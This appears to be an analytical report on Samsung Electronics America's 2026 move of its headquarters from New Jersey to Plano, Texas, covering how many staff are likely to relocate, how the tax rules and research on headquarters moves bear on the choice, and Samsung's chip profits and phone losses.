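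A later figure, by contrast, overstated how many employees left. E&E News' *Black, Asian employees hit hard by Trump's BLM HQ move* (2021) explained that the Interior Department had reported 287 employees, or 87% of those reassigned, leaving the bureau. The department had started from 328 positions, but 134 of these were vacant before the move. Coverage of SEA's 739 roles also confused jobs with people, although a layoff notice should at least exclude vacant positions.

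### Two Agriculture Department agencies' move to Kansas City

The second move involved the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which funds agricultural research. The Agriculture Department announced in August 2018 that both would leave Washington and in June 2019 that they would go to Kansas City. Staff then had about four months to decide whether to move, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022). The department spent money from Congress on relocation expenses and buy-outs, which are payments to people who agree to leave. Press Herald (2019) reported that anyone who was asked to move and declined faced formal removal.

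The Fence Post's *Fewer than half ERS, NIFA employees plan to move to Kansas City* gives the department's first count. At the research service, 72 people accepted relocation and 99 declined or did not reply. At the institute, 73 accepted and 151 did not. In total, 145 of 395 people (about 37%) accepted. The department expected these numbers to change before the deadline, so they do not show how many people moved. GAO found that each agency lost more than half its staff.

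An acceptance rate of about a third, such as this 37%, may be fairly normal for a move of this kind. The department's own briefing papers included a forecast, based on past relocations and discussions with employees, that 65% to 75% of the research service's staff would leave if it moved away from the Washington area. That implies only 25% to 35% would stay. Tim Cowden, who ran a Kansas City development group that had campaigned for the move, told the Press Herald that just over 36% was "very strong for any HQ relocation", though he had an obvious interest in making the result look good.

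### Why people refuse

Agriculture Department officials told GAO that employees' decisions about whether to move depended on family, their spouses' careers and their homes, among other things. This is plausible, but it is the officials' impression, as the department did not survey its employees. Its leaders told managers at the two agencies not to collect employees' views while planning the move.

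The farther an employer moves, the harder it is for workers to keep both their homes and their jobs. Union officials had suggested a site such as Raleigh, North Carolina, which would have let some employees keep their homes near Washington and make longer or weekend commutes. Few people could do that between New Jersey and Plano, so a worker whose spouse works in New York would usually have to choose between living apart and one of them giving up a job.

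The losses were also uneven. The number of Black employees at the institute fell from 134 to 47 between September 2018 and September 2021, so at least 87 must have left. The share of staff aged 40 or over fell from 75% to 58%. Older workers are more likely to have a house and children in school, which would make moving harder, but younger recruits could account for some of the fall.

How easily people can find work where they already live also affects whether they move. In Washington, some staff could move to another federal agency. E&E News reported that some of the 135 people who left the Bureau of Land Management took jobs elsewhere in the Interior Department. When the Agriculture Department planned another round of relocations in 2025, it expected fewer refusals because laid-off federal workers were struggling to find jobs, according to Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees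 will refuse relocation* (2025). The same reasoning would apply to SEA, whose workers had to decide while other large technology companies were also cutting staff.

Clear information also helps. Fortune (2024) reported that word of a possible relocation order began to spread at the social network X in late August 2024, around the time staff finally learned when the San Francisco headquarters would close. SEA's workers knew the destination from the first day and had about seven months before the move was due to be completed.

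### Which case is closer to Samsung's

Kansas City is probably the better comparison. The Bureau of Land Management spread its headquarters staff across many offices, and one employee complained to GAO that Grand Junction had no direct flights to Washington. SEA is moving people to one office in a large metropolitan area, where they will join more than 1,000 colleagues. Texas also has no personal income tax, so a worker who kept the same salary would take home more of it. These are reasons to expect an acceptance rate above 37%.

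SEA was offering people jobs in Plano while reportedly dismissing about 100 workers there. Someone who moved a family more than 1,000 miles could be laid off a few months later in a city where they knew nobody. Reuters reported fear of further cuts, which may have deterred people who would otherwise have moved.

How SEA chose who received offers could matter even more. The federal agencies asked everyone whose job was moving. If JBizNews is right that SEA first asked its staff whether they were willing to relocate, it may then have made offers mainly to people who said yes. The acceptance rate would then look high because most of the unwilling would never have received an offer. The number of people who moved would be a better measure than the acceptance rate of how many of the 739 kept their jobs.

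If SEA made offers without considering who was willing to move, an acceptance rate between a third and a half would be plausible. This is a guess based on two government moves, and a private company can pay more for relocation than an agency bound by federal limits.

### What different acceptance rates would mean

Suppose 450 of the 739 people received relocation offers, which fits Samsung's claim that a majority did. The other 289 would leave regardless. The table shows how many more would leave at four acceptance rates, two of them from the federal cases.

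| Acceptance rate | People who move | People who decline | Total leaving, including the 289 without offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3% (Bureau of Land Management, final count) | 105 | 345 | 634 |
| 30% | 135 | 315 | 604 |
| 36.7% (Agriculture Department, first count) | 165 | 285 | 574 |
| 70% | 315 | 135 | 424 |

Even if 70% of the 450 people with offers accepted, more than half of the 739 would leave. About 82% would have to accept for most of the group to stay with Samsung. If SEA had instead made 665 offers, covering 90% of the group, an acceptance rate of about 56% would be enough.

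Most people could therefore have lost their jobs even if, as Samsung says, most had offers. If SEA had offered all 739 a place in Texas and they had accepted at the Agriculture Department's rate, about 468 would still have left. Adding the 100 reported dismissals in Plano to the worst case in the table gives 734, which is below the widely reported "over 800".

### Lost workers and lost posts

If SEA replaces workers who decline to move with new hires in Plano, those workers lose their jobs but the number of US jobs stays the same. The Agriculture Department's agencies lost hundreds of people but almost no posts. Each had only about 150 permanent full-time staff in July 2020, but by June 2022 the research service had 285 and the institute 323, slightly more than before the move. The number of economists at the research service fell from 165 to 131 in a year and then recovered to 168. By September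 2021, 66% of staff at the research service and 79% at the institute had been there for two years or less.

The Bureau of Land Management recovered less fully. Vacancies at its headquarters rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020 and fell to 142 by May 2021. But its permanent headquarters staff was still 18% smaller in January 2021 than before the move, partly because it had abolished some posts or moved them to state offices. Hiring restrictions also slowed the recovery.

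In the hypothetical case with 450 offers and 30% acceptance, 604 people leave. SEA evidently wanted to keep the 315 posts whose holders declined, since it had asked those people to stay in them. If it refilled all 315 in Plano and abolished the other 289, the country would lose 289 jobs. If it refilled none, the loss would be 604. The loss could also be below 289 if SEA moved some of those 289 posts to Texas but gave them to different people.

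Samsung could settle much of this question by publishing SEA's headcount in Plano before and after the move, and the number of people it hired locally to replace those who stayed in New Jersey.

### Relocation as a way to shed staff

Critics sometimes describe relocations as disguised layoffs. An employer that wants fewer workers can move somewhere distant and offer everyone a job there, so that much of the reduction comes from people declining to move. It can then say that they chose to leave.

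Raúl Grijalva, the Democrat who chaired the House Natural Resources Committee, argued in the committee Democrats' *GAO Contradicts Trump Admin on Forced BLM Move* that staff losses had been the Trump administration's goal all along in moving the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters. GAO's findings partly support this, since a bureau memo listed reducing the headquarters workforce as one aim of a reorganisation that took place alongside the move. But GAO mainly criticised poor planning, which can cause heavy losses that nobody intended. The Interior Department said the move was meant to delegate more responsibility to the field and put staff closer to the land they managed.

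The Agriculture Department's case is similarly mixed. Its officials went ahead despite a forecast that a very large share of staff would leave, and their savings estimate assumed that nobody would. They evidently gave little weight to keeping the existing staff. However, the department then rebuilt both agencies to about their former size, which is hard to explain if the purpose of the move was to shrink them.

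Relocation is also a crude way to cut jobs, because the employer cannot choose who leaves. The institute lost seven of its eight budget staff in one year. By the end of March 2020 it had made no payments on that year's formula-based grants to universities, whereas in earlier years at least a third had received a first payment by then. An employer that only wants to lower costs would usually do better to cut the jobs it can spare.

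SEA told employees that it was eliminating jobs through a reduction in force, so it did not need the move as cover for all of its cuts. It would probably also have owed severance under New Jersey's rules to people who declined a job in Texas. And if SEA had wanted everyone in Englewood Cliffs to leave the company, it would have had little reason to offer most of them work in Plano.

It is still reasonable to suspect that Samsung used the move to cut staff, at least for some of the losses. Its statements show that it expected some refusals, and it may have welcomed them, because each one would let it remove a post without another dismissal. Its hiring in Plano would be the best test. If SEA refilled most of the posts that people declined, the refusals were a side effect of moving, but if it left most of them empty, the move partly served as a layoff, whatever the company had intended.

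## Why Texas: tax rules, business sites and research on headquarters moves

Samsung attributed the move to closer work between teams, its existing Plano campus and a growing technology and AI hub, and did not mention taxes. Bloomberg, citing Yonhap, reported that the aim was more "synergy" in the US business. Ellenberger (2026), in *Samsung moving its U.S. headquarters to Plano*, described an effort to centralise US operations in Texas.

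The part about teams is easy to believe because SEA's mobile and network businesses were already in Plano, far from the headquarters. Samsung Research America, a research arm of the group, also registered a $1.8 million project for an office in another Plano building in late 2022, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Samsung could have brought everyone together in New Jersey, but Plano had much more space. The reference to AI is harder to assess because Samsung did not name any companies, skills or partners that SEA would be closer to in Plano.

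Many critics in New Jersey instead blamed the state's taxes. Its top corporate rate is the highest in the country, but moving an office changes a company's corporate tax bill there much less than people might expect from the rate.

### How each state taxes a company like SEA

New Jersey's top rate of 11.5% combines the 9% corporation business tax that large companies ordinarily pay with a 2.5% Corporate Transit Fee, which helps fund the public transport operator NJ Transit. The fee has applied since 2024 to companies with more than $10 million of taxable income and runs until the end of 2028, according to the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *Corporate Transit Fee*. Companies above the threshold pay 11.5% on all their taxable income, not only the part above $10 million, according to Grant Thornton's *NJ enacts corporate transit fee surtax*. A company that exceeds the threshold by one dollar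 therefore owes about $250,000 more in tax than one exactly at it.

The $10 million refers only to income that New Jersey may tax. Apportionment, the rule that decides what share of a company's income each state may tax, used to depend partly on where the company had its people and buildings. Before 2012, New Jersey's formula was half sales, a quarter property and a quarter payroll, according to the New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA). The state then switched to sales alone.

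As a result, a company can owe New Jersey a lot of tax without having its headquarters there. *Very Big, Very Few, and Far Away* (Chen, 2024) reported that 81% of the roughly 600 companies that would pay the Transit Fee had headquarters in other states. Chen wrote for New Jersey Policy Perspective, a group that supported the fee, but the figure comes from state registration data.

Texas has no ordinary corporate income tax, but it does have a franchise tax on a company's "margin", which is broadly its revenue minus certain costs, such as the cost of goods or pay. The rate for 2026 and 2027 is 0.75%, or 0.375% for retailers and wholesalers, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Franchise Tax*. SEA sells goods to retailers, but it may not meet the conditions for the lower rate.

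Texas also apportions its franchise tax by sales alone. The Texas Comptroller's *Franchise Tax Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies cannot choose the older formula that includes property and payroll. With more than 1,000 employees in North Texas, SEA presumably owed this tax already.

### What moving an office does to the tax bill

Samsung does not publish SEA's state tax returns, so this example uses invented figures. The example company has $400 million of US taxable income and makes 3% of its sales in New Jersey, about the state's share of the national population. Its New Jersey headquarters accounts for 40% of its payroll and 30% of its property. The company then moves the whole headquarters to Texas, while its customers stay where they are. The table applies today's tax rates to both formulas.

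| Formula | Income taxed in New Jersey before the move | Tax before | Income taxed in New Jersey after the move | Tax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales only (current) | $12 million | $1.38 million | $12 million | $1.38 million |
| Half sales, a quarter each property and payroll (before 2012) | $76 million | $8.74 million | $6 million | $0.54 million |

Leaving would have saved the company about $8.2 million a year under the old formula, partly because its New Jersey income would have dropped below the Transit Fee threshold, but it saves nothing under the current formula.

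The move doesn't change the company's Texas tax bill either. If the company had a national margin of $2 billion and made 9% of its sales in Texas, it would owe about $1.35 million before and after the move.

One exception is P.L. 86-272, a 1959 federal law that prevents a state from taxing the income of a company whose only activity there is soliciting orders for goods. According to the New Jersey Division of Taxation, protected companies pay the state only a minimum tax and no Transit Fee. If SEA kept only salespeople in New Jersey, it might therefore avoid nearly all of the $1.38 million in the example.

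SEA might struggle to qualify. It reportedly planned to leave a small group in New Jersey for local operations, and work such as installation or technical support can be enough to make a company taxable. Its affiliates could also disqualify it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *New Jersey Tax Survival Guide* (2022), the state's position was that a company loses its protection if any member of its combined group (related companies that file one return) does more than solicit orders. The firm considered that position unconstitutional.

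The timing also weakens the tax explanation, because New Jersey's top rate was the same when Samsung chose to stay in the state as when it decided to leave. New Jersey approved the Transit Fee on 28 June 2024, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4704* (2024), and Samsung confirmed its move to Englewood Cliffs that August. An earlier surtax had applied the same 2.5% rate from 2018 to 2023 to companies with more than $1 million of taxable income in the state, according to the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *Surtax*.

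New Jersey 101.5's *Another corporate giant is leaving NJ* reported that Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who took office in 2026, had proposed other corporate tax changes that would raise about $650 million a year. One would limit companies' use of pandemic-year losses to reduce their tax, according to CoStar News. Samsung may have disliked the proposals or seen them as a sign of worse to come. But even with its headquarters in Plano, SEA would face the same rules on its New Jersey income unless it qualified for the federal protection.

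### Costs that do move with the office

Personal income tax depends much more on where people live and work. New Jersey's rates run from 1.4% to 10.75%, while Texas has no personal income tax, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *These factors may have affected Samsung’s choice to leave NJ for Texas* (2026), which reproduces a NorthJersey.com article. A single person in New Jersey who earns $150,000 pays roughly $7,000 a year in state income tax.

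The employee gets the tax saving at first. SEA benefits only if it can pay less in Plano or recruit more easily there. If it filled 500 such jobs in Texas and lowered pay by the full amount of the tax, it would save about $3.5 million a year, although workers would probably resist giving up the whole gain.

Housing could have a similar effect. The same article put the average home at $571,373 in New Jersey and $302,187 in Texas. These are statewide averages, and the gap between Bergen County and Plano, both fairly prosperous suburban areas, may be quite different.

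John Boyd, whose firm advises companies on where to locate, described personal income tax, property tax and housing costs as "even more burdensome" than the corporate tax rate (Fazelpoor, 2026, *Expert weighs Sherrill agenda, NJ competitiveness*). He argued that they lead employees to demand higher wages and force companies to spend more on relocation and housing support when they recruit from other states. This explanation is plausible, though Boyd's firm earns its money from companies considering a move.

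Property tax on the building is a small cost. The 2026 bill for 700 Sylvan Avenue was $720,338, or about $600 for each of the 1,200 people who worked there. Public records do not show whether Unilever, the owner, passed this cost on to SEA.

SEA could probably save far more by having one headquarters instead of two large offices. At an assumed rent of $30 a square foot, its 270,000 square feet in Englewood Cliffs would cost $8.1 million a year. Combining the offices could also remove duplicate jobs, such as those in finance, personnel and marketing support. Eliminating 100 jobs that each cost $150,000 in pay and benefits would save $15 million a year, more than ten times the entire New Jersey corporate tax bill in the example.

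These are rough illustrations, but the differences are large enough to suggest that taxes on SEA's profits were not the main financial reason for the move. The differences are also consistent with the reorganisation Samsung announced with the relocation.

### Research on taxes and business location

State taxes affect where companies operate. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) uses confidential Census data on business establishments (individual sites such as offices, shops and factories) from 1977 to 2011. It covers firms with at least 100 employees and operations in more than one state.

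Governments may change taxes in response to the economy, so comparing states before and after a tax change can mislead. Giroud and Rauh instead compared two kinds of firm in the same state. Ordinary corporations pay corporate tax, while the owners of partnerships and similar "pass-through" businesses pay personal tax on the profits. If a corporate tax rise causes closures, it should affect corporations but not pass-through businesses.

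Giroud and Rauh found that when a state raised its corporate tax rate by one percentage point, corporations reduced the number of their establishments there by about 0.5% and employment at existing establishments by about 0.4%. Around half of the effect came from firms shifting activity to other states where they already operated. The effects were similar when they looked only at large tax changes that states had made for reasons such as inherited budget deficits, which makes it less likely that local economic conditions explain the results.

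SEA fits the general pattern of a company moving activity to a state where it already has a site. But a one-point rise in a state's corporate tax rate reduced the number of corporate establishments by only 0.21% in states that apportion income by sales alone, compared with 0.67% in states where sales counted for a third of the formula.

At the lower rate, New Jersey's 2.5% Transit Fee would reduce the number of such establishments by about 0.5%. Multiplying the estimate by the full 11.5 points gives about 2.4%, but that extrapolates far beyond the tax changes in the data, which were typically well under one point.

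These averages cannot rule out a tax motive in a particular case. Publicly traded companies and those in industries that can move easily responded more strongly, and the effects grew over time. Giroud and Rauh also counted headquarters in the same way as factories and shops, though a headquarters may be easier to move.

They also found that corporations' employment and number of sites did not respond measurably to changes in personal income tax rates. Some response would be likely if those rates raised companies' wage costs as much as Boyd suggests. Headquarters may still be an exception, because they employ many well-paid people who can compare job offers from several states.

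*Why and where do headquarters move?* (Strauss-Kahn and Vives, 2008) tracked 26,195 headquarters in 276 US metropolitan areas from 1996 to 2001, during which about 1,500 moved. Its definition of headquarters included regional management centres and some sales offices, so it would cover a national sales subsidiary like SEA. One example in the paper is Salomon North America, the US arm of a foreign sporting goods company, which moved from Massachusetts to Portland.

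In their model, a company first decides whether to move, then chooses a region or city size, and finally picks a metropolitan area. Good airports had a "dramatic impact" on the choice. Headquarters also tended to go to places with low corporate taxes, low average wages, plenty of business services and other headquarters in the same industry. Headquarters moved more often if they had larger sales or belonged to foreign companies.

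Several of these findings fit SEA, which is foreign-owned and has large sales. Its move also follows a pattern already common in the 1990s, when the New York area lost headquarters and growing Sun Belt cities gained them. Airports probably had little influence on the decision, since North Jersey and the Dallas area both have major ones.

The finding on corporate taxes applies less well here. During those years, New Jersey and many other states still counted payroll and property in their tax formulas, so moving a headquarters could directly reduce a company's tax bill. New Jersey has since dropped both, which removed much of that incentive. A low-tax state can still attract managers who look only at the headline rate or who see it as a sign of how the state will treat business, but these effects are separate from any saving on SEA's taxes.

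### How New Jersey's politicians and business groups reacted

NJBIA (2026) attributed Samsung's departure to New Jersey's tax and regulatory climate. Its president, Michele Siekerka, said the number of Fortune 500 companies headquartered in the state had fallen from 22 in 2018 to 15 in 2025. The association wanted lawmakers to drop a proposed Climate Superfund Act and let the Transit Fee expire, among other measures.

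The fall in the Fortune 500 count is a reasonable cause for concern, but it is weak evidence about SEA. The list ranks American companies by revenue, so a state's count can fall when companies merge or grow too slowly, as well as when they move their headquarters. Siekerka also cited ExxonMobil, whose shareholders had just voted to move its place of incorporation from New Jersey to Texas, but its headquarters were already in Texas.

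Republicans in the state Assembly blamed Sherrill and posted a picture of two other Democrats, Kim and Gottheimer, at the opening of the Englewood Cliffs offices. Sherrill had been governor for only a few months, so most of what they criticised predated her term. John Azzariti, a Republican assemblyman, told Fazelpoor that Texas had spent years making itself attractive to employers while New Jersey kept adding costs and regulations.

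Sherrill's office declined to comment to NorthJersey.com and New Jersey 101.5, and Gottheimer does not seem to have responded publicly. In March, before the announcement, Sherrill told a business audience that slow permits and uncertainty were driving companies away. Permits are an unlikely reason for SEA to leave an office that was already open, though her point may hold for firms that want to build.

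James Hughes, a professor of urban planning at Rutgers University, called the move "a tough deal for New Jersey" but said Samsung was also giving up some of the country's best schools and Bergen County's sizeable Korean American population. He thought Samsung's Korean executives would value that community. These advantages probably helped keep Samsung in the county for four decades, so its departure suggests that other factors had become more important.

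Schools, house prices and the top tax rate had not changed much since August 2024, and Samsung had used the Plano campus since 2019. These factors can help explain why Samsung chose Texas, but not why it changed its mind within two years. Pressure on profits in its consumer businesses more likely explains the timing.

### Whether the chip plants explain the choice

Some commentators linked the move to Samsung's chip plants. Joseph Foudy, an economics professor at New York University, told NorthJersey.com that Samsung was trying to consolidate its headquarters "within a few hours' drive" of its technology operations in Texas.

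However, SEA does not run those plants, which belong to Samsung Austin Semiconductor, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. Taylor is about 34 miles from Austin, as The Real Deal's *Samsung lands state grant for Austin semiconductor plant* (2025) notes, and roughly three hours by road from Plano. The drive is short enough for occasional executive visits but too long for people at the two sites to work together every day.

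Managers do not always want their headquarters near their factories. Strauss-Kahn and Vives describe Boeing's decision to move its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, when its chief executive wanted it to be separate from existing operations. They thought better communications had made it easier to separate the two, but they also cite research by Henderson and Ono showing that companies still consider the distance to their factories.

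The chip plants may have helped indirectly, because Samsung's large investments have given it close relations with Texas officials and made the state familiar to its leaders in South Korea. But the mobile and network teams in Plano are a much better explanation, because people at headquarters would work with them.

### Incentives and the New Jersey lease

Samsung's chip business in Texas has been offered large public incentives, but none of them were for moving SEA's headquarters. State and local authorities offered about $981 million to attract the Taylor plant, including a 30-year property tax abatement, according to The Real Deal. The federal government awarded Samsung Austin Semiconductor up to $4.745 billion. The state later gave the same subsidiary a grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung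 Austin Semiconductor*.

It is less clear whether SEA received anything from Plano. When CoStar asked about incentives on 2 June, a city spokesperson said only that the project was "still in its early phase". No agreement with Samsung seems to have become public by early December, but the city could still approve one, or it may have offered help in a less visible form.

Plano pays companies to move there. In February 2026 it approved its largest incentive package yet, for the telecoms company AT&T, according to CoStar News' *AT&T lands Dallas suburb’s biggest incentive package yet for new headquarters* (2026). AT&T planned to spend $1.35 billion on a new campus in the city. A resident calculated in TX3D News' *Plano Approves AT&T Incentive Deal Tied to $1.35B Investment* that the job-based part of the deal, which was tied to a threshold of 10,000 employees, came to roughly $1,000 per employee.

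At the same rate, SEA would receive about $1 million for 1,000 jobs, and possibly less because it is moving into space it already leases. That is small compared with the possible savings from combining offices, so an incentive from Plano is unlikely to have been the deciding factor.

The Englewood Cliffs lease is a bigger uncertainty. Unilever did not answer CoStar's questions about the building, and neither the length of Samsung's lease nor the cost of leaving early appears to be public. Companies often sign office leases for ten years or more. If SEA had nine years left at the assumed $8.1 million a year, it would owe about $73 million unless it found another tenant, negotiated a payment to Unilever or had the right to end the lease early.

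Until it resolved the lease, SEA might save little or no rent by moving. It would also have to pay for relocations, severance and perhaps new hires in Plano. Samsung must have expected the move to be worth these costs, and a smaller combined workforce is the most obvious way to recover them.

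## Samsung's financial results: record chip profits and weak consumer products

When Samsung opened its offices in Englewood Cliffs in September 2025, its phone business was making a healthy profit. By 30 June 2026, when SEA told some employees about the reduction in force, the phone business was losing money and the chip division was earning record profits. Samsung's operating profit for April to June exceeded its total for the previous three years, according to FBC News' *Samsung posts record Q2 profit on AI chip demand despite share fall* (2026).

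### Results for chips, phones and televisions

The table gives revenue and operating profit in trillions of won for the second quarter (April to June) and third quarter (July to September) of each year. Minus signs mark losses.

| Business | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: revenue | 27.9 | 127.5 | 33.1 | 147.1 |
| Chips: operating profit | 0.4 | 89.2 | 7.0 | 106.5 |
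| Phones and networks: revenue | 29.2 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| Phones and networks: operating profit | 3.1 | −0.7 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Televisions and appliances: revenue | 14.1 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Televisions and appliances: operating profit | 0.2 | about −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Whole group: revenue | 74.6 | 171.5 | 86.1 | 195.3 |
| Whole group: operating profit | 4.7 | 89.5 | 12.2 | 107.4 |

These are Samsung's own figures, apart from one estimate. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Samsung (2026), and the third-quarter consumer results come from 박 (2026), *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. The 2025 figures come from two Samsung releases, one reprinted in LEDinside's *Samsung Electronics Announces Second Quarter 2025 Results* and the other cited as Samsung (2025). The group totals also include Samsung's display business and Harman, its audio and car electronics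 business.

Samsung described its second-quarter loss on televisions and appliances only as "slight", but it can be estimated at roughly 0.1 trillion won. The whole consumer division lost 818.8 billion won that quarter, according to Money Today's *Sold at triple the price, Galaxy phone costs* (2026). The estimate subtracts the 0.7 trillion won lost on phones and networks.

Profit fell in the consumer businesses even though sales rose. Revenue from phones and networks was about 14% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter and 11% higher in the third, although The Next Web had blamed "softer smartphone sales" in July. From January to September, the consumer division's revenue rose by more than 9 trillion won while its profit fell by about 10 trillion, according to *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월* (전, 2026). The division still made a profit of a little over 1 trillion won over the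 nine months, because its first-quarter profit exceeded its losses in the next two quarters.

### The first loss on phones

In early July, two securities firms forecast that the phone business could make its first-ever quarterly loss, according to Financial News' *Samsung Memory Soars, but Galaxy Struggles* (2026). On 30 July, Samsung announced a second-quarter loss of 0.7 trillion won for phones and networks, after a profit of 2.8 trillion won in the first quarter. Money Today's *Samsung Smartphones Post First Loss… Profitability Plummets Amid Sharp Memory Price Surge* (2026) called it the first quarterly loss since the launch of the Mobile eXperience unit, a slightly narrower claim than "first-ever" because Samsung sold phones long before it set up the unit.

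Samsung does not publish a separate profit figure for phones. But the network business did better in that quarter than a year earlier, so it is unlikely to have caused the loss. Engadget's *Samsung's mobile division posts first-ever loss due to soaring memory prices* gave a loss of 800 billion won, but that figure covers the whole consumer division.

The loss on phones and networks narrowed to 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, less than some people had feared. New folding phones sold well and raised Samsung's average phone price. Job cuts at SEA are unlikely to explain the improvement, because dismissed workers in New Jersey were probably on the payroll for nearly the whole quarter.

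### Whose profit was $58.5 billion?

Samsung's group-wide profit in the second quarter was about 89 trillion won ($58.5 billion), as The Next Web reported in its July coverage of the cuts. Tom's Hardware reported the same figure but mistakenly attributed it to the chip division.

The number comes from Samsung's *2Q 2026 Pre-Earnings Guidance* (2026), published on 7 July, which estimated the group's operating profit at 89.4 trillion won and gave no figures for the divisions. FBC News converted that amount to $58.44 billion, at about 1,530 won to the dollar. Tom's Hardware also described its figure as a 19-fold increase on the year before, which matches the group's rise from 4.7 trillion won. The chip division's profit rose more than 200-fold, from 0.4 trillion won.

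The mistake made little difference, because Samsung's full results put the chip division's profit at 89.2 trillion won, or 99.7% of the group's. Losses on consumer products roughly cancelled out the profits of its other non-chip businesses. The won had strengthened by then, so *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026) converted nearly the same group profit to a larger dollar figure.

### How AI data centres make phones more expensive

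Phones and AI data centres compete for DRAM, the working memory that nearly all computers use. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips and placed beside the processor. Data centres also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers.

Memory makers cannot add production quickly. Samsung's memory lines ran at 100% of capacity from January to September 2026, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. At full capacity, making more memory for data centres usually means making less of something else. Samsung said it had focused on server products in the second quarter "despite limited capacity".

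Analysts told Reuters that the rapid growth of high-bandwidth memory had tightened the supply of conventional memory for phones and PCs, FBC News reported. *삼성전자 "내년 스마트폰 최상위 모델에 무게…메모리값 상승 대응"* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung said the shortage of mobile memory began in the fourth quarter of 2025. That was just after the Englewood Cliffs offices opened.

Scarcity then pushes up contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 58% to 63% in the second quarter of 2026. Prices for LPDDR5X, a type of DRAM made for mobile devices, rose 78% to 83%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in *The Burden of Memory Prices Is the Same for Competitors* (Song, 2026). At that rate, memory that cost a phone maker $50 in the first quarter would have cost about $90 in the second.

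Samsung makes memory chips itself, but this seems to have given its phone business little protection. Song explains that Samsung has run its chip and consumer divisions almost as separate companies since 2009. Some of the chip division's customers compete with Samsung in phones, and the separation is meant to reassure them that the consumer division won't learn their plans. Each division has its own balance sheet and income statement, and pays interest when it uses the other's money.

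The prices Samsung paid for mobile memory in the first half of 2026 were about 211% above their 2025 average, according to Money Today. The chip division's selling prices rose by about 220%. The two figures cover different mixes of products, and Samsung also buys memory from Micron and Kioxia, but there is no sign that the chip division gives Samsung's device business a large discount.

### What this does to the cost of one phone

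The research firm Counterpoint estimated that memory made up 42% of the cost of parts in a premium phone in the second quarter of 2026, Money Today reported. The share had risen 29 percentage points in a year, from 13%.

As a hypothetical example, if a phone's parts cost $400 in 2025, memory would have accounted for $52 and the other parts for $348. If the other parts still cost $348 in 2026 but now make up 58% of the total, the total is $600 and the memory costs $252. The parts then cost $200 more overall, and the memory costs nearly five times as much.

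That is a little steeper than other estimates. According to Song, Samsung told employees that memory prices had risen more than fourfold in a year. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reported an increase of nearly 300%, or almost fourfold. The difference may come from phones with more memory or from rounding in the percentages.

Samsung's average phone price in the first half of 2026 was only about 7% higher than the 2025 average. On a $1,000 phone, that would bring in an extra $70 and leave $130 of the higher memory cost uncovered. The actual fall in profit was smaller because cheaper phones contain less memory, and Samsung also sold more expensive models and cut other costs. In the second quarter, profit from phones and networks was 3.8 trillion won lower than a year earlier, or about $40 for each of the roughly 61 million phones Samsung sold.

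If Samsung's own chip division supplied the memory, the extra $200 is a cost to the phone business and revenue to the chip division, so it doesn't directly change the group's profit. But the phone business's loss still reflects a real cost to the group, because Samsung could have sold the same production capacity to a data centre customer at a very high margin.

Samsung does not seem to have published how much its divisions pay each other for phone memory. Money Today reported that Samsung spent 3.05 trillion won on mobile memory in the second quarter, about 1 trillion more than in the first, but did not make clear whether this included memory from Samsung's own chip division. The total is about $33 per phone, which seems too low to be the full cost when a premium phone may contain more than $200 of memory. The figure therefore probably leaves out much of what Samsung buys from itself.

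### Competition from Apple, TCL and Hisense

Tom's Hardware and The Next Web named Apple as a second source of pressure on Samsung's phone business. Global market shares give that explanation only limited support. Samsung's share of phone shipments rose by two percentage points to 22% in the second quarter, while Apple's rose by four points, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in EMSNow's *Global smartphone market down 4% in 2Q26 while Apple and Samsung soared*. Both companies sold more phones in a shrinking market, so they gained share from other makers. In the third quarter, Samsung's share was 23%, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Baburajan (2026) in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*.

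Apple could have taken sales from Samsung in the United States while both companies gained worldwide. Apple is much stronger there, and SEA competes with it directly. Samsung's own list of American markets where its brand ranks first includes televisions but not phones.

Competition also makes it harder to pass on the cost of memory. Financial News described a vicious cycle in which higher phone prices weaken demand. But some of Samsung's losses result from its own strategy. According to Song, TM Roh, the head of the consumer division, held an employee briefing in August at which the company argued that rivals faced the same costs and that it should use the shortage to gain market share. Samsung was prepared to accept lower profits on cheap phones for a while, and reportedly sold some Galaxy A models at a loss in some countries.

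TCL and Hisense, two Chinese manufacturers, sell large televisions for less than Samsung usually charges. Samsung still had 29.5% of the world television market by value, according to its latest quarterly report, up slightly from 29.1% in 2025. This suggests that the Chinese companies were not taking much of its television revenue in 2026, although Samsung may have defended its share with lower prices or more advertising.

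The television and appliance business was already weak before memory became scarce. It lost 0.1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, when phones still made a profit of 3.6 trillion. A year later its loss doubled to 0.2 trillion, which Samsung attributed to lower demand for televisions after a big sporting event and to higher material and shipping costs for appliances. Memory prices probably explain most of the fall in phone profits, but much less of the losses in televisions and appliances. SEA sells all of these products, so it was exposed to both problems.

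### The investment plan of June 2026

Samsung's spending on chips may also be linked to the cuts, since a company might save money in one business to invest in another. A headline dated 29 June, the day before SEA sent its notices, put a Samsung investment plan at 2,655 trillion won, or roughly $1.7 trillion at the early July exchange rate. The headline, listed in 每日经济新闻's *三星电子第三季度净利润75.21万亿韩元，预估89.06万亿韩元* (2026), does not give the plan's period or location, or specify that the money is for chips.

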